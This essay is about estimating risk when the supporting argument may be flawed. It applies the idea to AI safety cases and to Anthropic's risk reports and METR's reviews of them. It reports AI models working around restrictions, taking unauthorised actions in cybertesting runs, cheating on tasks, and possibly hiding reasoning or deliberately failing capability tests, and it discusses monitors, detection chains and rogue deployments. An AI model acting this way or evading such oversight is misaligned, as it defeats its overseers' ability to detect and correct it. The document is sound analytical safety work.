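The risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the consultant claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation to lower the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total. In Ord and colleagues' example, the claimed risk is one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-1,000 risk if it is, which brings the total to just over one in a million.

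An unsound argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but if the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk can be only very slightly lower. The insurer's 1% estimate could be wrong in either direction. If there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk is 1.4%. The total stays under the 2% limit as long as the risk given a flawed argument is below 11%.

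Error rates in medical research and practice give a rough idea of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat this as a minimum for the share of papers with serious flaws. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong.

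They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave out something that the theory covers. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation, as with the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another metric. The probability that the argument is sound is then

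P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

The insurer's theory might be that agents behave in use much as they do in tests, and its model is the three stages and the list of pathways. If the insurer gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance of being adequate, and the arithmetic a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 15% chance of containing a flaw.

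For example, a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The analysis turned out to be flawed because it counted the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety. Any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Nobody fixed this until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

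That makes P(X | not A) the hardest number to choose, as Ord and colleagues admit. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and one should accept the claimed probability of one in a billion, the overall estimate would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the claimed figure.

### Measuring confidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out its argument claim by claim, so an assessor can try to estimate P(A) claim by claim too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. The case they assessed was a template for arguing that an advanced AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks.

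One worked example covers a small part of the safety case, the claim that the developer will detect any new type of attack and switch the AI system off within seven days of the attack's appearance. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the company takes the system offline within another one. These add up to seven days only if there is no delay between the steps, so the method requires the developer to state that assumption as a separate "side-claim". Each of the three smaller claims also has its own evidence and side-claim. For the shutdown, these are a successful drill and the claim that the drill was realistic. This part of the case therefore has seven components, three links from evidence to claim and four side-claims.

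The team then searches for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. One defeater here is that executives under commercial pressure might not follow the emergency plan. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team search first, then colleagues outside the team, and finally outsiders, because people who write a safety case want it to succeed. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

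Doubts that remain after this need an explicit decision to accept them. That is awkward for attacks of an unknown type, which the developer monitors for because it can't assess them in advance. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, it would have to assess those attacks.

Barrett and colleagues then estimated probabilities for individual claims and defeaters using 50 simulated experts, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The simulated experts saw one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 past forecasting questions, the simulated experts' answers were better calibrated and less extreme than those of a public forecasting site. They gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of being valid. Repeated runs agreed closely, but copies of one model can easily share the same error. Answers that avoid extremes are also poor inputs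 when many probabilities are multiplied together, as Yudkowsky's third complaint implies.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities. One multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts. If every component has to hold, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their individual chances of failing, so

confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

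Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption here too, but this lower bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent. Their example uses made-up values, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three smaller claims, which multiply to give a confidence of 0.2. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the lower bound is zero.

They then asked how good each component would have to be for 95% confidence in the fragment. With seven equal probabilities p, the two methods give

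p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Confidence in every component must be about 99.3%, including any forecast of what executives will do under pressure. A full safety case has many more components. With 100 components at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would be only about 50%.

This is the multiple-stage problem again, but here it makes the analyst too pessimistic about safety. Making a hidden assumption explicit improves the argument but lowers the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to adjust the result upwards for this, which brings back some of the subjectivity the method was meant to reduce. They also caution that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak points.

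Practitioners are even more sceptical. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive view. At the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* presented a new method that uses the way an argument breaks down its claims.

Even a rough figure can go into Ord and colleagues' formula. If the insurer is 95% confident in its argument for a 1% risk, and thinks the risk would be 20% if the argument failed, the total is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, just under its limit. For a claimed risk of one in a million, 95% confidence would be far too low, because even a 1% risk if the argument failed would add one in 2,000 to the total.

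### Two lines of argument

A second argument for the same claim can also increase confidence in it. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, study safety arguments with two such "legs" and compare them to a system with two versions of a program, only one of which has to work. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, start from the same research on diverse software.

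The comparison also suggests why a second leg may add less than expected. Suppose the insurer has one argument based on staged thefts and another based on simulated sessions, each with a 10% chance of being unsound. If they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. But both might rely on the dummy database being a good copy of the real one. If there is a 5% chance that it isn't, and this would undermine both arguments, the chance that both are unsound is at least 5%, or about 5.3% if their remaining flaws are independent. Adding a third argument that relied on the same database could not bring the chance that all three are unsound below 5%.

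Assurance 2.0 includes a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence,

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Suppose an insurer is 80% sure after a first test that its agent is safe, and a safe agent would certainly pass the second test. If an unsafe agent that had passed the first test would pass the second half the time, the probability of a pass is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a pass raises the insurer's confidence to 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. If such an agent would pass only one time in ten, a pass raises confidence to 0.8 / 0.82, or 98%. A second test that resembles the first is usually closer to the 89% case, because an unsafe agent that passed one is likely to pass the other.

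Ord and colleagues found a good example of an argument with separate legs in a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The first leg was that, according to several physical theories, any such black hole would decay at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The last leg depends on observations of old stars, so a mistake in the theory of how black holes decay would not undermine it.

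## How AI developers and evaluators have used the decomposition

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, for instance by undermining safety research. They had three kinds of evidence and did not think any of them was enough on its own, whereas any one part of the collider argument would have been enough to show that the collider was safe.

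Anthropic (2025) presented evidence on Opus 4's capability, propensity and monitoring, which correspond to success, attempt and detection. Opus 4 often made clear errors in work that took more than tens of minutes. Anthropic found no sign of dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next, and it called its monitoring safeguards incomplete but not trivial. It also went through nine pathways to harm and stated how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave. The evidence was less reassuring about harm that takes a single action than about harm that takes a long, careful plan. Anthropic could least rule out a leak of its own confidential information, which is the pathway most like the insurer's theft but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

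Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" but not completely negligible. It gave no precise probability because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

In this argument, a model's unreliability lowers the probability that sabotage succeeds. It also raises the probability of detection, because Anthropic expected an unreliable model to fail visibly often enough for somebody to notice. A more reliable successor would therefore be more likely to succeed and harder to catch.

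### What METR questioned

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the rating but listed three "significant" issues with the support for it. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the conclusion.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not plan a deception without some of it showing up in the reasoning the model can write out before it acts. METR replied that the model might naturally leave misaligned goals out of that reasoning, or might have learned to do so in training. On evaluation awareness, METR argued that recognising a test may be so easy that the model never needs to reason about it in writing, so Anthropic had less reason to trust its alignment tests than it claimed.

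METR's remaining issue was that Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the complexity of the sabotage needed to succeed on each pathway, mainly for undermining safety research and poisoning training data. METR wrote that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions at all.

Hidden reasoning and evaluation awareness could have a common cause. If training discouraged the model from writing down incriminating thoughts, propensity tests and monitoring would both become less reliable. METR asked how much training pressure of this kind there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible, but further investigation showed that it might have been significant, and Anthropic revised parts of its report. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. The rating therefore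 relied heavily on capability, the factor most likely to change with the next model.

METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. In May, METR (2026) was more critical. It did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its "very low" rating for a different risk, that of AI automating research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from such automation was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

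### Attempt and success as two pillars

By April 2026, Anthropic had made the multiplication almost explicit in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The report starts from the observation that a model can cause harm through one of the pathways only if it attempts the harmful action and the action succeeds. One part of the assessment estimates the risk of an attempt, and the other estimates the risk that an attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. The second part combines the probability that an unhindered attempt would succeed with the probability of detection, as Sandia's equation does.

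Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". However, its tests of covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without leaving a trace, support its estimates of both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, both estimates will be too low.

| Report | Main model | Pathways | Rating for misalignment |
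|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

The April report has fewer pathways because Anthropic left out those that depend on outside use of Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by enough to move the report's rating up to the next term, which shows the limits of a verbal scale.

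### The model of August 2026

Anthropic's August report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It calls a computation misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. The report first splits the total into three parts:

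total risk = covered + uncovered + engineered

*Covered* risk comes from unintended misalignment that leads to harm through one of eight listed pathways. *Uncovered* risk comes from unintended misalignment that leads to harm through any other pathway. *Engineered* risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system caused on purpose, for example by tampering with training data.

Anthropic then divides the covered part by what it knows. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it appears in so few situations that training and testing could plausibly miss it. Each kind gets a product of three factors:

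R(known) = P(known) × H(known) × U(known)

R(pervasive) = P(pervasive) × H(pervasive) × U(pervasive)

R(context-dependent) = P(context-dependent) × H(context-dependent) × U(context-dependent)

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it exists and nothing prevents the harm, and U is the share of that harm safeguards fail to prevent. The covered risk is the sum of the three products.

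P, H and U differ slightly from the three stages of the insurer's calculation. H combines the attempt rate, the chance of success and the severity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the insurer's agent is disposed to make one attempt a year, half of those attempts would work, and a loss costs $3 million. Then P is 0.1 and H is 1 × 0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million. With U at 0.2, the expected loss is $30,000 a year.

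U has to be a share of the *harm*, not of the attempts. Suppose a misaligned agent takes 100 harmful actions. Ninety-nine would cost $1,000 each, and monitoring stops 99% of those. The other would cost $1 million, and monitoring stops it half the time. On average, about 1.5% of the actions get through, but they account for 46% of what all 100 would cost without monitoring. An analyst who used the monitor's miss rate as U would get about one-thirtieth of the correct total.

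Anthropic gives its ratings in words:

| Kind of misalignment | P: it exists | H: harm if it exists | U: share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for P × H together | | Low |

P is high for known misalignment because Anthropic has seen examples, such as models working around restrictions to finish a task. It expects these to cause little catastrophic harm because it believes the models are only trying too hard to do the job. The risk from pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on P, since H has no rating and could be very large. Anthropic rates both the uncovered risk and the engineered risk as low.

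The eight pathways are the same as in Anthropic's 2025 pilot, except that they omit the leak of confidential information, which Anthropic had found the hardest to rule out. Leaving it out makes sense in a report on catastrophes, but an insurer that copied the list would miss the incident it cares about most. thezvi also objects to generalizing from the list to other dangers. If Anthropic listed eight dangers and then prepared for those eight, its success with them is poor evidence about a danger it did not think of.

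### Why the rating rose

According to thezvi's account, Anthropic's claims together would still imply that the covered risk is "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of those claims. One reason was an incident at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment is unlikely to arise by accident and easy to spot if it does.

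Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the records of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during UK AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports such actions in nine of 43 test runs (21%). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate does not estimate how often such actions would occur in ordinary use. Even so, the August rating was missing a lot of relevant evidence.

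As thezvi points out, the rating would have had to rise anyway, because Anthropic rates the engineered risk as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so it could not be "very low" unless "low" was only an upper limit for the engineered risk.

METR has also reviewed this section of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Such reviewers can check the reasoning, but if the underlying evidence is wrong, they will probably be wrong too.

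### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.

Five of the other seven claims depend on this one to some degree. Anthropic thinks that known misalignment does little harm partly because it has seen no sign that anything worse underlies it. It considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely because it would have noticed such misalignment in earlier models, and it makes a weaker version of the same argument for context-dependent misalignment. Its two claims about mitigation assume that monitoring would detect problems. The claims about uncovered and engineered risk rest mainly on other grounds. As thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail if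 the first one were false.

If it were false, several factors would rise together. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a harm of 1 is a catastrophe and each product is P × H × U:

| Kind of misalignment | Without strong covert capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.00015 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0225 |
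| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014 |
| Total | 0.00035 | 0.039 |

If the models have strong covert capabilities, the expected harm rises about 110-fold, from 0.00035 to 0.039, although only one factor rises more than sevenfold. If there is a 5% chance that they have these capabilities, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.00035 + 0.05 × 0.039, or about 0.0023, and 85% of it comes from the case in which they do. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives only 0.0009. A 0.9% chance of these capabilities is enough to double the expected harm from 0.00035, and people can easily call a probability higher than that "unlikely".

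A false first claim would also undermine the rating for mitigating pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, a review of the training process, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates each line alone as supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 10% before any of this evidence, and each of the four lines of evidence would independently reveal it half the time. If none of them does, the probability falls to about 0.7%. But if a fifth of pervasively misaligned models would have strong covert capabilities and pass all four checks, the probability falls only to 2.7%. Models with these capabilities account for 80% of that remaining probability.

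Safeguards have to work in those remaining cases. Suppose they would prevent 70% of the harm from a model that can't hide its misalignment and 10% from one that can. If 80% of the remaining cases involve a model that can hide, safeguards prevent 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%, or 22%, of the harm, so 70% would be the wrong figure to use. Anthropic says that harm in these cases is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. thezvi disagrees for much the same reason, arguing that if nobody has noticed pervasive misalignment, it has probably escaped the safeguards too. Anthropic's claim is modest, though, and safeguards such as limits on what a model can access may work even if nobody notices the misalignment.

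The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from tests of whether models can reason opaquely, hide their actions and choose the right moment to misbehave. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and fail on purpose, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Finding no such capabilities therefore proves little on its own, as with the insurer's quiet year.

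### The four links of the mitigation argument

Anthropic argues that safeguards would probably work against most harm from its internal use of AI. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times before the harm became catastrophic. If the model did act many times, many of those actions would happen where Anthropic could monitor them, and Anthropic would then probably detect at least one. After detecting one, it would probably respond well enough to prevent the rest. The argument covers only threats that Anthropic considers reversible, and it excludes the case of a model quietly doing worse work than it could.

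If each link has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 41%. This figure is cautious because Anthropic might also catch a model that acted only once.

Using the average number of attempts can overstate the chance of detection. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being detected. A model that makes ten attempts then has an 89% chance of being detected at least once. If half of misaligned models would make 19 attempts and half would make only one, the average is still ten, but the chance of at least one detection is 98.6% for the first group and 20% for the second, or about 59% overall. Models that make only one attempt matter most if a single action can cause most of the damage.

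Whether misaligned behaviour occurs in monitored places depends on what triggers it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, which monitoring might cover poorly. Repeated attempts then add little to the chance of detection, as with the agent that used the same unmonitored route ten times. In its April report, Anthropic mentioned a similar coincidence, in which the situations that trigger misaligned actions also happen to be good opportunities for doing harm. It expected this to be rare but possible.

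thezvi's main doubt is about telling dangerous misalignment apart from the kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Staff who often see models break small rules to finish a task may file a serious warning sign with the rest. Detection would then have worked, but nobody would respond. The same habit could also lower the detection rate if staff tune the monitors to ignore familiar misbehaviour, so one cause would weaken two links.

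The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were a small trial of this chain. Models made repeated attempts and the company kept transcripts, but nobody noticed for months. thezvi asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice worse behaviour, given that it began looking only after the events at OpenAI. Monitoring is more extensive in ordinary internal use than in these tests, but the break-ins show that repeated attempts and good records don't guarantee timely detection.

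### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) organises similar evidence without a formula. It covers four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) from mid-February to mid-March 2026 and analyses 44 documented incidents of misalignment. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission or control. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one.

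The three headings, means, motive and opportunity, come from criminal investigation and roughly match the stages used here. Means are the capabilities that make success possible, and motive corresponds to propensity. Opportunity covers more than a single session or run, and includes agents' access and gaps in oversight.

Showing that all three are present does not show how often they lead to an incident. Many of the insurer's employees have access to the customer table, know how to copy it, and would like an extra $300,000, but almost none of them will steal it. A minimal rogue deployment could be plausible even if a catastrophic one is very unlikely, so METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's low rating for catastrophic risk.

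METR found that 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. It had good reason not to multiply these figures together. Multiplying 16% by a 20% miss rate gives about 3%, but that isn't the probability of any event, because one figure is a share of successful tasks and the other is a share of artificial scenarios.

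Because this approach concludes only what is plausible, it can't show whether the risk is rising or falling. If better monitoring halved the chance that a rogue deployment went unnoticed, agents might still plausibly have all three, and the conclusion would not change.

### Words or numbers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, now calls for Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report is structured like a calculation but gives its results in words instead of numbers.

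It is reasonable to describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a probability in 2025, and giving a figure such as 0.03% would have implied knowledge that nobody had. People also tend to remember a number and forget its error bars, which is roughly what happened with the 1975 reactor study. A word can express a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, including kinds that nobody knows how to convert into a probability.

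But words like "low" and "very low" are easy to mix up. METR called the sabotage risk "low" in the summary of its 2025 review and "very low" in the conclusions. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a document describing the models and their test results, because it had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". Less than two months later, the main news about the August report was a change from "very low" to "low". Without definitions, readers can't tell whether the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

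Readers also can't multiply verbal ratings without first assigning them numbers, and they may choose different ones. Suppose one reader takes "high" to mean 50% and "low" to mean 1%, while another takes them to mean 100% and 10%. For known misalignment, which is rated high, low and low, the first reader gets 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 and the second gets 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is 200 times higher.

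Wording matters most near a threshold. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it would also have been consistent with a factor of 1.2.

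A developer can define terms such as "very low" without claiming much precision. If "very low" meant below one in 1,000 and "low" meant between one in 1,000 and one in 100, readers could compare reports from different years and companies, even with such wide bands. The harm needs a definition too. Anthropic's April report comes close to giving one, with its example of a very large effect being an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood started at 10%, a 50% increase would add five percentage points, and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing that increase would add one in 20,000 to the overall likelihood.

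The case for using words instead of numbers is strongest for the total risk and the chance of unknown misalignment, because there is little data on either. It is much weaker for detection, because a company that stages attacks on its own monitoring knows how many it staged, what share it caught and how long detection took. Readers can't use those figures if the company tells them only that detection is "likely".
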